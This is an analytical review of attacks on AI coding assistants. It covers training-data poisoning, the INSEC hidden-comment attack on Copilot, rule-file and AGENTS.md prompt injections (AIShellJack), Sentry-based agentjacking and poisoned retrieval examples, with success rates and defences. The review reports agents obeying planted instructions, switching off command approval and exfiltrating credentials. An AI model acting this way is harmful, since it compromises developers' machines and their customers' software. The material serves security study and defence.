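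Chen and colleagues turned the contents of known scam sites into ordinary programming requests and gave them to four commercial or openly available models. On average, 4.24% of the generated programs contained a malicious web address. The researchers then tested seven models released in 2025 on 1,377 requests that had produced such addresses from all four earlier models, and failure rates ranged from 12.9% to 47.3%. These figures overstate the risk in everyday programming, because the requests came from scam sites and the second test used only those that all four earlier models had failed. But they show that malicious material from the web can reach users through a model's training, without a trigger or special access.

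Unusual behaviour does not prove that anyone planted it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without any trigger words, but in 27.2% when told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of wording, with 250 answers for each, so chance may have inflated this difference. It did find statistically significant effects for several politically sensitive terms. It does not know the cause but thinks it unlikely that the model was deliberately trained to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have accidentally linked these terms with bad behaviour in general.

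Poison Fountain, a campaign that began attracting attention in January 2026, openly asks website owners to feed code with subtle errors to AI companies' data collectors, according to SC Media and Futurism. It aims to make models worse in general, which probably requires much more poisoned data than planting a triggered behaviour does. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a model's overall loss of quality grows with the poisoned share of its data, so a fixed number of bad pages would matter less as the training set grew.

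## The 2025 experiment that steered GitHub Copilot through its input

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) describes INSEC, an attack that changes the model's input, whereas poisoning changes the model itself. INSEC adds the same short comment to every completion request before it reaches the model, and the developer never sees the comment. On security-sensitive tasks, the attack raised GitHub Copilot's vulnerability rate from 16% to 67%, while Copilot's ordinary suggestions stayed almost as good as before.

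The attacker needs a position between the developer and the model, such as through a malicious editor extension, but doesn't need access to the model's weights or training data. The attack can therefore work on a commercial service that is already running.

### The attacker's aim

Normally, the developer receives the completion m(P). Under INSEC, the developer receives

m(f(P))

where f is the attacker's change to the prompt. The prompt contains the code before the cursor, p, and the code after it, s. INSEC puts its comment directly above the line that the model is about to complete and leaves s unchanged.

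Jenko and colleagues wanted the attack to produce flaws often, keep ordinary code working and add almost no delay. They measured the first two aims as follows:

vulnerability rate = average over security-sensitive tasks of Pr[v(p + c + s) = 1]

correctness ratio = pass@k with the comment / pass@k without the comment

Here c is the completion, p + c + s is the finished program, and v is 1 if the program contains the flaw and 0 otherwise. Pass@k is the share of programming tasks for which at least one of k completions passes all the tests. If the correctness ratio is close to 100%, the developer has little reason to suspect that anything has changed.

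INSEC adds the same comment to every request because it has to work quickly. Detecting which requests involve security would take time and might require a separate model. The fixed comment adds only a few tokens to each request.

An attacker could instead send the developer's requests to a malicious model, but matching Copilot's quality and speed would be expensive. Jenko, He and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Practical Attacks against Black-box Code Completion Engines*, an earlier version of the same work, that inserting flaws into the completions on their way back to the developer would also be difficult and costly. With INSEC, the commercial model writes the flawed code itself and fits it to the program.

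### Searching for the comment

The researchers found the comments by trial and error, searching separately for each type of flaw. Some of the starting candidates were instructions to use the insecure code or avoid the secure code. Others implied that the program had already made a visitor's input safe, so that the model would leave out that step. The researchers also showed the model insecure code and had it write the comment most likely to come before it. The remaining candidates were random tokens and a general note that the code contained a vulnerability.

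The search keeps the 20 best candidate comments. In each round, it copies every comment, replaces some of the tokens in the copy with random ones, and measures how often each comment leads to flawed code on a small set of tasks. It then keeps the best 20 of the old and new comments. After a fixed number of rounds, the researchers choose the winner using tasks not used in the search. The search and selection require only the model's completions, which any user of the service can get.

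The search does not reward working code, so Jenko and colleagues relied on a short comment, usually five tokens, to avoid breaking the code. In their tests on StarCoder-3B, a small, freely available code model, one token was too few for the attack to succeed. At 80 tokens, the comments began to produce fewer security flaws and more broken code.

Good starting candidates and the search contributed about equally. On StarCoder-3B, the starting candidates alone gave a vulnerability rate of 50%, a search that began with random tokens gave 49%, and the two together gave 73%. In some cases, the search could not improve on the starting candidate. For example, a plain request for an encryption key of an unsafe length worked every time on CodeLlama-7B, a Meta model. On GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, an OpenAI model, a comment naming an unsafe function worked 65% of the time. The search raised this to 96%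 by keeping the function's name and replacing the rest with characters meaningless to a human reader.

Most of the final comments were hard to interpret, mixing words, code, non-Latin letters and emojis. Jenko and colleagues released their code and test data but not the comments. They informed the developers of the tested models and services 45 days before making the work public.

The most expensive search on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct used 2.1 million input tokens and 1.3 million output tokens, and cost about $5.80 for one type of flaw. For the freely available models, a search took around six hours on a graphics card and cost an estimated $6 to $12.

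### Why ordinary code is mostly unaffected

At a security-sensitive point in a program, the secure and insecure versions often differ by only a few tokens, and the model has seen both many times in training. In the web shop's customer search, for example, the model can either use a question mark as a placeholder for the visitor's text or join the text directly to the database command. Both are plausible, so a small change to the input can change which one it writes. A function that sorts a list usually involves no such choice, and a capable model can ignore a comment unrelated to the task.

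GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's average vulnerability rate rose from 17% to 73%, which multiplies the odds of a flawed completion by about 13. An increase of that size would make a completion that the model chose one time in six the most likely one, but a completion that it chose once in a million tries would still be too rare to matter in practice. The effect varies between tasks, so the factor of 13 is only an illustration.

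Jenko and colleagues also attribute the attack's success to the models' ability to follow instructions in comments. Better models may be both easier to steer and less likely to break ordinary code. In the StarCoder2 family, the attacked models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters had vulnerability rates of 62%, 67% and 73%, and correctness ratios of 84%, 88% and 93%.

If this explanation is right, a flaw that required a different design for the whole program might be much harder to produce with a short comment. The researchers tested only flaws that differ from secure code by a few tokens.

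### Results on Copilot and other models

The tests covered 16 CWEs in Python, JavaScript, Ruby, Go and C/C++. For each CWE, the researchers prepared 12 tasks that had both a secure and an insecure solution. They drew on an earlier study of Copilot and real code on GitHub, used GPT-4 to generate more tasks where needed, and reviewed the tasks by hand. They used four tasks per CWE for the search, four to choose the final comment and settings, and four for the final test.

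In the final test, each model completed every task 100 times. CodeQL scanned the completed code using only the rules for the flaw in question. The researchers checked a sample of 50 scan results by hand and found that 98% of the reported vulnerabilities were real.

To measure correctness, they removed one line from working solutions to HumanEval problems and asked the models to fill it in. The table gives averages over all 16 CWEs. The last two columns are correctness ratios for one suggestion and for the best of ten.

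| Model or service | Vulnerability rate before | Vulnerability rate after | Correctness ratio, one suggestion | Correctness ratio, ten suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3B | 14% | 74% | 78% | 97% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 24% | 76% | 90% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | 17% | 73% | 101% | 100% |
| GitHub Copilot | 16% | 67% | 96% | 100% |

The earlier estimate of shipped flaws uses Copilot's rise of 51 percentage points. That figure comes from automated queries to the service as it was in June 2024. No developers took part, so the experiment does not measure how many flawed suggestions people would have accepted.

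The averages hide large differences between flaws. These are some of the results for CodeLlama-7B:

| Flaw | Vulnerability rate before | Vulnerability rate after | Correctness ratio, one suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (Python) | 3% | 70% | 94% |
| Path traversal (Python) | 14% | 88% | 96% |
| Off-by-one error (C/C++) | 0% | 96% | 92% |
| Command injection (Ruby) | 0% | 92% | 60% |
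| Buffer of the wrong size (C/C++) | 6% | 10% | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting (JavaScript) | 98% | 96% | 94% |

Three of the 16 flaws, including cross-site scripting, already appeared in at least 84% of CodeLlama's completions without an attack, so the attack could hardly make them more common. For the other 13, the average vulnerability rate rose from about 8% to 72%. The overall rise of 52 points therefore understates the attack's effect on tasks that the model usually handled safely. However, a developer would probably notice if 40% of the correct Ruby suggestions disappeared.

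The attack may affect ordinary suggestions more than the HumanEval results show, because HumanEval problems are short and self-contained. Jenko and colleagues ran a second test on 333 examples from real repositories, comparing each predicted line with the one the programmer had written. The attack reduced exact matches from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct by about 12%, although the model's suggestions remained very similar to the programmers' lines on a looser measure. A different line can still be correct, so this does not contradict the HumanEval result. But it suggests that the comment changes some ordinary completions even in one of the models that seemed unaffected. The researchers did not report this test for Copilot.

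The position of the comment also matters. In a test on StarCoder-3B, placing it directly above the completed line gave a vulnerability rate of 73% and a correctness ratio of 77%. Moving it to the very top of the file lowered the vulnerability rate to 49% but raised the correctness ratio to 96%. An attacker who cared more about going unnoticed might prefer the top. The top-of-file result also matters for attackers who can write to a project's files but cannot tell where the developer's cursor will be.

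An attacker can do all the searching privately on a downloaded model instead of on the target. Comments developed on StarCoder-3B raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's vulnerability rate from 22% to 55%, and those developed on CodeLlama-7B raised it to 59%. Comments developed directly on the OpenAI model raised it to 73%, so most of the effect carried over between models from different companies.

The researchers also combined comments for several flaws, putting each on its own line. With four at once, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's vulnerability rate and correctness ratio both remained high. With all 16, the model produced flaws at almost twice its normal rate, but the longer text made more of its ordinary code fail. Combining comments suits an attacker who does not know what the victim is working on, since one extension could cover several common flaws.

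### Getting between the developer and the model

Jenko and colleagues built an extension for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. It finds the Copilot extension's files and adds a short function that inserts the comment into each request. After installing it, the developer only has to restart the editor once. In their demonstration, Copilot first completed a database query with the safe question mark placeholder. After the change, it inserted the value directly into the query, which made it vulnerable to SQL injection.

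The researchers did not distribute the extension. They cite reports of malicious extensions with millions of installations and argue that the marketplaces' scans are easy to avoid. An attacker might give the extension a name close to that of a well-known one or offer a feature that developers want.

A request can also change after it leaves the editor. Jenko and colleagues mention intercepted requests and malicious wrappers, which are services that pass a developer's requests on to a commercial model. Ordinary web encryption should stop a stranger on the same network from altering a request, but it does not protect against a wrapper, because the developer sends the prompt to the wrapper in a form it can read. A wrapper could add a comment to every prompt without installing anything on the developer's machine.

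The makers of assistants also rely on outside companies. Until autumn 2026, Cursor used the contractor Fireworks to train and run models. Anyone who controlled such a contractor's servers could in principle change many users' prompts at once. None of the sources here reports such an attack.

### Could the attacker already do worse?

Jenko and colleagues acknowledge that an editor extension may be able to read files, steal access keys and run commands with the developer's permissions. An attacker who can do this may have little reason to make Copilot suggest insecure code.

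The researchers reply partly that the attack is hard to notice. The developer sees a responsive assistant that writes working code, and the altered requests go to the same service as before. The flaws can also outlast the extension. Uninstalling it leaves its change in Copilot's files, and restoring those files doesn't fix the flawed code the developer has already accepted. That code may run on a company's servers and expose its customers.

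An attacker had this choice in October 2026 and chose to attack the machine. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker first obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and Fireworks had exposed. The key gave access to old records from coding agents, a few of which still contained customers' credentials. The attacker used these to reach some of Cursor's internal tools. With another stolen credential, the attacker placed altered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the cache that supplied Cursor's extension marketplace. The copies were available for about 11 hours on 29 October, and up to 5,000 users may have received them.

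OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that only one file differed from the normal extension. Someone had added 66 lines that ran before the legitimate code. OpenSourceMalware said its copy came from Open VSX, the public registry behind Cursor's marketplace. Cursor later investigated and concluded that Open VSX never had the malicious version.

Neither account describes any change to Claude Code's prompts or suggestions. Cursor's *Security notice* explains that the added code collected details about the machine and its user, tried to authorise the attacker to log in remotely, and set up background scripts to keep a connection open. The attacker could not have logged in to most machines, because the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to turn on remote login. Cursor still warned users that uninstalling the extension might not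 stop the background scripts.

This case supports the objection, because the attacker controlled an extension for a coding assistant and used it as an ordinary way into a computer. A single case cannot show what most attackers would do, but direct access is an obvious first choice for someone who wants passwords and keys.

It also shows that an attack by that route is easier to trace and clean up. The malicious code left a login key, scripts and network traffic, and Cursor could publish a program to remove what the code had installed. After an INSEC attack, Cursor could have removed the altered extension but would have had no similar way to find the flaws in its users' projects. Under the earlier estimate's assumptions, one security-sensitive completion for each of 5,000 developers would have added about 130 flaws to finished software.

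However, the extension used to demonstrate INSEC alters Copilot's own files, so comparing them with the version GitHub published would reveal the change. The 11 hours in the Cursor case do not show how long a quieter attack would have lasted, because Cursor's account suggests that it had already discovered the wider intrusion before the malicious extension appeared.

The objection is weaker when the attacker controls a wrapper or a contractor's servers. For simple code completion, this attacker can read and change the prompt but cannot run commands on the developer's computer, so insecure suggestions may be the best way to cause lasting harm. If the developer uses a coding agent, the objection applies again, because the attacker could change the model's replies and perhaps make the agent run a command.

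INSEC seems best suited to an attacker who wants a weakness in a particular company's product and can wait for it to ship, since there are more direct ways to steal access keys.

### Finding or blocking the comment

Jenko and colleagues suggest that makers of assistants warn users when the same text appears unusually often in their requests. This could work well because INSEC adds an identical comment to every request. But the 2024 version of the paper places the warning in the editor, where the attacker may control the software. A check on the maker's servers would be safer. Either check would have to allow for text that legitimately repeats, such as a copyright notice, and an attacker could avoid exact repetition by using several comments.

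The researchers also suggest that makers look for users who send the many similar queries that a search requires. Copilot's usage limits did not stop the researchers. Better monitoring could make a direct search harder, but an attacker could still develop comments on a downloaded model and accept a success rate of 55% to 59% instead of 73%.

The remaining suggestion is to clean the prompt before the model reads it. The researchers tried several versions of this and related defences, mostly on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct:

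| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a comment asking for secure code | Vulnerability rate fell from 76% to 62%, compared with 22% without an attack |
| Allow only basic Latin characters and symbols | After a new search, the attack still raised the rate from 17.1% to 73.1% |
| Remove all comments | Correctness fell to 89.6% of normal, averaged over several models |
| Reject prompts with high perplexity, strict setting | Caught over 89% of attacked prompts, but correctness on ordinary tasks fell below 30% of normal |
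| Reject prompts with high perplexity, lenient setting | Rejected no ordinary prompts, but caught no attacks |

The researchers did not run a new search against the request for secure code, so they tested this defence only under easy conditions. An attacker who knew about the request could include it in the search and might make the attack succeed more often again.

Perplexity fails as a filter because ordinary code can be as hard for a model to predict as code with the attack comment. Since INSEC changes every request, a filter that reliably detected the comment would also block most of the developer's harmless requests. Such detection might be acceptable as an alarm if the maker responded by repairing the extension, but it's much less useful as a permanent filter.

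Removing all comments would presumably defeat INSEC in its normal form, but Jenko and colleagues measured only how this defence affects correctness. It reduced correct completions by about a tenth, which they consider too much because developers use comments to tell the assistant what they want. The defence might also fail to stop a modified attack. When the researchers attacked StarCoder-3B with their text inserted as code instead of a comment, the vulnerability rate was still 67%, although the correctness ratio dropped to 66%.

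Scanning the finished code looks more promising than Jenko and colleagues suggest. They argue that developers rarely configure static analysers well and that an attacker could choose flaws the analysers miss. Both points are reasonable, but as in Poison with Style, only completions that CodeQL flagged counted as successes, so the same rules would have caught all of them. The researchers leave combining INSEC with disguised code like CodeBreaker's to future work.

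### Whether it still works

All the models in the experiment are old. The GPT-3.5 model dates from September 2023 and the Copilot version from June 2024. Jenko and colleagues chose GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct because it was OpenAI's most capable model with a completion interface. No published study appears to have repeated the full INSEC search on a leading model of late 2026.

Zhao and Geng (2025), in *A Simple Adversarial Attack against Code Completion Engines*, reported a similar attack that uses a language model to write a natural-looking but misleading comment. The attack raised the vulnerability rate by more than 68 percentage points across 12 CWEs. But the study again used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, so it is not evidence about newer assistants, and it relied on another language model to judge the results.

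Munir, Quinzan and Roberts ran the closest recent test, reported in *Hidden in the Comments* (2026). They gave ten freely available models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, 700 unfinished pieces of a Python web application, each with a plain comment describing an insecure way to finish the code. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completions contained a flaw of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on 700 ordinary coding tasks.

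This large gap reflects differences between the tasks as well as the effect of the comment. The ordinary tasks mostly had little to do with security, while every attack task passed a visitor's input to a sensitive operation. Munir and colleagues also told the models to complete the parts marked by the comments, so the insecure instruction was the task itself. INSEC, by contrast, has to change the result when the developer has asked for something else. The study shows that these models readily follow insecure instructions, which is weaker than showing that a short, irrelevant-looking comment can steer them.

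Its comparisons between models are more useful. In three pairs, each made up of a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions, the extra training lowered the rate of flawed code by only 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 percentage points. The results showed no clear relationship with model size or release date. However, several of the models were as old as those in the INSEC experiment, and none was a leading commercial model.

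Scanning caught some of the flawed completions but missed many. Bandit, a static analyser for Python, missed 79% of them. A small language model used as a reviewer missed 29%, and the two combined with another analyser missed 22%. Completions were classed as flawed based on the combined results of several automatic tools, not human review. A leading model would probably be a better reviewer than the small one.

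Munir and colleagues give one example from a current large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In July 2026, it refused a direct request for code that would let users change their own administrative settings, but wrote the insecure code when the request appeared as a to-do comment in an unfinished program. This suggests that safety training may apply less reliably to code completion than to conversation, though one example cannot show how often this happens.

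*From Completion to Editing* (2026) similarly says that newer models resist simple prompt injections better than early ones did, but that models that fill in code between two passages are highly susceptible to malicious text on either side.

The attack could work better or worse on newer models. They may be more likely to write secure code, which would make them harder to steer with a comment. But they also follow instructions better, and an attacker can run a new search whenever a maker updates its model. The original search cost less than $10 on a commercial service, and the researchers' code is public, so the maker of a current assistant could repeat the experiment cheaply.

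## Project files and retrieved code that the assistant obeys

INSEC works only if the attacker's software sits between the developer and the model. Attackers can often steer a coding agent with much less access, by planting text in one of the many files and outside services it routinely reads.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from material

The software around a model can label the parts of a prompt, for example by marking where the developer's request ends and a file begins. But these labels are also tokens, so they do not create a separate channel for instructions. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a design flaw in coding agents, one that safety filters cannot fully fix.

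Better labels would solve only part of the problem, because much of the material is supposed to contain instructions. Suppose a developer copies an open-source web shop and asks an agent to get it running. The project's README, its introductory file, lists packages to install and scripts to run. The agent can't do the task if it ignores every instruction in the file, so it has to judge whether each one serves the developer's request, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes tests in which instructions hidden in README files led agents to send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases.

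### What changes when the model can run commands

After a successful injection, an agent may install a package, change a file or send data over the internet before anyone reads its output, whereas a chatbot produces bad text that the user can still reject.

Agents normally ask before taking risky steps, but developers can turn these requests off, and planted text can sometimes do the same. Liu and colleagues describe a vulnerability in GitHub Copilot that let text hidden in a project's source files make the assistant change an editor setting so that its terminal commands no longer needed approval. In Windsurf, an AI editor, a malicious instruction in a filename was enough to leak data, because the editor added the filename to the prompt.

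The agent's problem-solving also helps the attacker, because the agent can adapt to a machine where conventional malware, which follows a fixed script, might fail. In one test, the researchers planted an instruction for Cursor to find stored credentials for a cloud service, without saying how. Cursor searched the entire disk, narrowed the search to users' home folders and then listed the files in the folder where such credentials are usually kept.

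### The AIShellJack experiment

In an earlier experiment, the same team measured how often such attacks succeed (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Your AI, My Shell*). They built a test system, AIShellJack, with 314 test cases, each a short instruction planted in an instruction file. An attack counted as successful if the agent ran the unauthorised command while doing an ordinary task for the developer.

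The cases cover 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the methods attackers use. They range from listing the files on a machine to creating user accounts and copying data out. The researchers took the actions from a public library of small Linux tests that security teams use to check their defences. They removed openly criminal language from the descriptions because it might have made a model refuse. They placed each description in a template that gave the action an innocent technical purpose and presented it as compulsory. Most cases described the action in English and left the agent to work out the command.

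The researchers took five rule files, Cursor's form of instruction file, from a popular public collection and planted these instructions in them. They paired each file with a suitable GitHub project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines. In every run, they asked the agent to refactor the project (reorganise its code without changing what it does) according to the rules. The agent had three minutes, and the editor approved all of its commands automatically.

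The researchers ran all 314 cases on each of the five projects using Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses a model for the user. On a TypeScript project, they also tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot, each with two leading models of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This made 2,826 runs in total, one for each case in each setting.

### How the researchers judged success

An agent can carry out the same action with different commands, so the researchers could not simply look for an exact match. Their program split the expected command and the agent's commands into pieces, treated 26 pairs of commands as equivalent, and calculated

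r = matching pieces / all pieces of the expected command

A run counted as a success if r was at least 0.2, or if any matching piece was part of the attack rather than routine setup such as creating a folder. Two researchers checked 339 runs by hand and found that the program's classification was correct in 99.1% of them, despite this seemingly very lenient rule. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks carried out the whole intended action. If that share held everywhere, the range of 41% to 84% for attempted attacks would become roughly 37% to 75% for completed ones.

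### What raised and lowered the success rate

In Cursor's Auto mode, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. The editor and model affected the rate more than the project did, as the TypeScript results show.

| Editor and model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto mode | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
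| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Liu and colleagues also give 76.8% for Cursor with Gemini, but their breakdown of successes and failures matches 73.9%. With either figure, Gemini was far more vulnerable in Cursor than in Copilot. It was the more vulnerable of the two named models in Cursor but the less vulnerable in Copilot, so a model's resistance depends heavily on the software around it. When the attack failed in Copilot with Gemini, the agent had usually run commands, but only ones that belonged to the developer's task.

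Success also varied with the attacker's aim. Cursor's Auto mode carried out 91% of the instructions to gather information about the machine, 68% of those to obtain credentials and 56% of those to send data out. The 56% figure comes from only nine test cases, each tried on five projects.

The wording of the developer's request hardly mattered. In a smaller test with 20 cases, the attack succeeded in 15 to 19 of them for each of five different requests. One request asked only for a new README and did not mention the rule file, but the agent found and read the file anyway.

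Success depended heavily on the attacker's wording. Of the 20 attacks, 15 succeeded with the full template, 17 with only the heading that made the action compulsory, none with only the innocent explanation, and one with almost no framing. Liu and colleagues conclude that attackers need strong framing in general, but the heading alone seems to account for nearly all of the effect.

The researchers did not run the tasks with clean rule files, so the study has no direct baseline for how often the agents would have run similar commands anyway. The near-zero results with weak framing suggest that they would rarely have done so, at least in these 20 cases.

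The experiment approved every command automatically, which gave the attacker a large advantage, but it also made the planted text easier for the agents to recognize by leaving it undisguised. In a variant that did not rely on running commands in the terminal, the researchers planted instructions to write the harmful commands into a program file, which the developer might later run as part of normal work. The harmful commands ended up in the file in 277 of 314 tests. The editors and models date from mid-2025, so the exact rates probably no longer apply.

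### How planted files reach developers

AIShellJack starts with the malicious rule file already in the project. Developers import rule files from strangers, along with skills, which are packaged instructions that teach an agent a particular task. Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a scan of 3,984 skills by the security company Snyk, which found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. Of the skills Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware. Publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

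Some project files can do harm even if no model reads them. Google Cloud describes a malicious settings file for Cursor inside a folder presented as a coding challenge. When someone opens the folder, the editor reads the file, which causes hidden code to be downloaded. Security scanners missed the file for several days, and Google has linked it to an attacker it was already tracking. An attacker who shares a project can therefore target the editor, the agent or both.

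### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

The AGENTS.md case is a rare example of a prompt injection found on a working developer's machine. Forever Security, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, reported it on 22 October 2026. According to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, its software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious, before the package ran any code. The researchers then looked into why the agent had tried to install it and traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder.

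The file was about 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, it contained instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add a new tool server to its settings, supposedly to prepare for the user's task. Starting this server would install the package. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, adds that the file also contained instructions for Codex to open a second session with approvals and isolation turned off. Codex's settings apply to the whole computer, so the attacker's command would have run again in later sessions, in any project.

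Forever Security then ran the attacker's file on an isolated virtual machine. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that only opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. A short request to install a package was usually refused, and the researchers attribute the file's success to its length and dull tone. AIShellJack had succeeded with a blunt demand, so there is probably more than one way to make a planted instruction look legitimate.

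The researchers also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, though they had not found one on any customer's machine. In it, they presented a server they controlled as a company's internal gateway and asked the agent to send its requests there. Claude Code redirected its requests in about half of the tests. Those requests carried the user's login token, which an attacker could use to take over the account. The server could also reply in place of the model and send the agent commands.

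These rates apply only once the file is in place and someone has started an agent in the same folder. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads counts as trusted after the user has worked there.

### Why an agent would start in Downloads

A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder and choose its name and contents. Operating systems try to stop people from running downloaded programs without approval, but they do not apply this protection to plain text. Forever Security showed that a page could deliver an AGENTS.md file without a click. Its report calls the download silent. According to David, however, the news site BleepingComputer tried the demonstration and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a notification, while Brave asked for permission.

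The attack works only if the user starts an agent in the Downloads folder. One of the researchers told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just downloaded. Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, and *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions there.

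The customers are companies, so a large company may be counted because of a single employee, and 1,300 sessions may be a tiny share of the total. Still, the figures show that the habit is common enough for an attacker to exploit. About a quarter of agent sessions also opened a real browser, so an agent could visit the malicious page with nobody there to see the notification.

### What remains unknown about the case

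Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer, who the attacker was, or how many other victims there were. The researchers showed that a website could have put the file there, but they have no evidence that one did.

It is also unclear how much harm the package would have done. David reports that the campaign behind it delivers malware to Windows computers, but that the planted file used a macOS tool to start the installation. The injection might therefore have worked on a Mac but installed a package that had no effect there.

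KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that the test results come from a company that sells protection against this kind of attack, and that nobody else has checked them. It also notes that since September Claude Code has read AGENTS.md when a folder lacks its own instruction file, CLAUDE.md. An attacker may therefore reach users of both Codex and Claude Code with a single file, though the one on the customer's machine was written for Codex.

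Either OpenAI or Anthropic could make its agent treat the Downloads folder differently from a project folder. Forever Security therefore goes too far when it says "There is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch" on the grounds that an agent that follows its instruction file is working as intended. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) found no public response from either company as of 2 November.

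### Text from outside the project

An agent that can consult other services may receive planted text even when every file on the developer's machine is clean. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how Tenet Security demonstrated this in June 2026 with Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A website that uses Sentry normally contains a public key for submitting errors, which an outsider can use to submit a false report. Tenet formatted its false reports to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing a problem. When a developer asked an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through MCP and ran the command it recommended.

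Tenet calls this agentjacking and reports a success rate of 85% across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, agents at more than 100 companies ran the researchers' harmless test package. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept false reports, but these are not necessarily all vulnerable, because the attack also requires a developer to connect an agent to Sentry and ask it to fix errors.

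The outside text does not have to be malicious. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a study of llms.txt files, which websites publish to guide language models. Researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors and found 120 such files that pointed to packages or domain names nobody had registered. They registered a few of the names and published packages that would contact their server when run. The first machine contacted the server within an hour. An attacker could do the same without writing any instructions, by registering a name that a trusted website already recommends.

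### Poisoned examples that the assistant looks up

Some assistants search a library of code for examples similar to the developer's request and add the best matches to the prompt. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model relevant code to work from without retraining it. If q is the request and E is the set of retrieved examples, the completion is

m(q, E)

*CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes an attack on E. The attacker publishes an insecure example in a public repository or data set and waits for someone to collect it into a library. Up to that point, the attack resembles training-data poisoning, but the example never changes the weights of the model m. It affects a completion only when the assistant retrieves it, and deleting it from the library ends its effect on later requests. By this report's definitions, the attack is prompt-level manipulation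 carried out with poisoned data. It is not a prompt injection, because the example does not have to contain an instruction.

The retrieval system activates the attack, as a trigger does in a poisoned model. The attacker guesses a task that developers will ask for, such as downloading a log file, and writes an example for it. When a developer makes a matching request, the system adds the example to the prompt. One copy can be enough, whereas the training attacks in earlier sections used dozens to thousands of poisoned files. Adding clean code on other subjects to the library gives little protection because the search doesn't retrieve it.

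Gadey and colleagues made each example from a real function in which programmers had fixed a security flaw. They changed as little as possible to put a flaw back. In the log-file function, for instance, they replaced the check that kept requests inside the log folder with an operation that only removed surrounding spaces. They then added a comment falsely claiming the code was safe.

The researchers made 85 such examples in Java and C, covering ten CWEs, and added them to a library of 12,053 clean ones, so that 0.7% of the library was poisoned. They wrote one request for each example and gave it to three models, along with the three best matches from the library. Another language model, GLM-5.1, judged whether the resulting code contained the intended flaw. The last column of the table shows the results when a defence called CodeGuarder added security advice to the prompt.

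| Model | Flawed results | With added security advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |
| Code Llama, 13 billion parameters | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 16 billion parameters | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |

Without the defence, the search retrieved the poisoned example every time. The researchers had written each request to describe what its example did, which made retrieval easier. They partly addressed this by rewording all the requests. The search still found every poisoned example, and Code Llama produced 78 flawed results, compared with 79 before the rewording.

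Code Llama also wrote the flaw in 25 of 85 cases when the library contained safe versions of the same examples, so the attack raised its vulnerability rate from 29% to 93%. The increase varied by flaw. Improper input validation rose from none to all ten cases, while a flaw in how programs load stored data rose only from three cases to five.

The false safety comments contributed very little. Without them, the attack on Code Llama still succeeded in 77 cases. The code itself seems to have been the main influence on the models' output. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, Qwen's output scored 0.594 against the poisoned examples and only 0.169 against the safe originals.

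A poisoned example can also reach developers whose requests the attacker did not anticipate. For this to happen, the search has to retrieve the example and the model has to produce a flaw:

share of affected requests = share that retrieve poison × share of those with flawed results

In a test with 50 unrelated requests, the search retrieved a poisoned example for eight, and six of those led to flawed code (12% of all requests). Some of the six might have led to flawed code anyway, since the researchers don't report results for these requests without poisoning.

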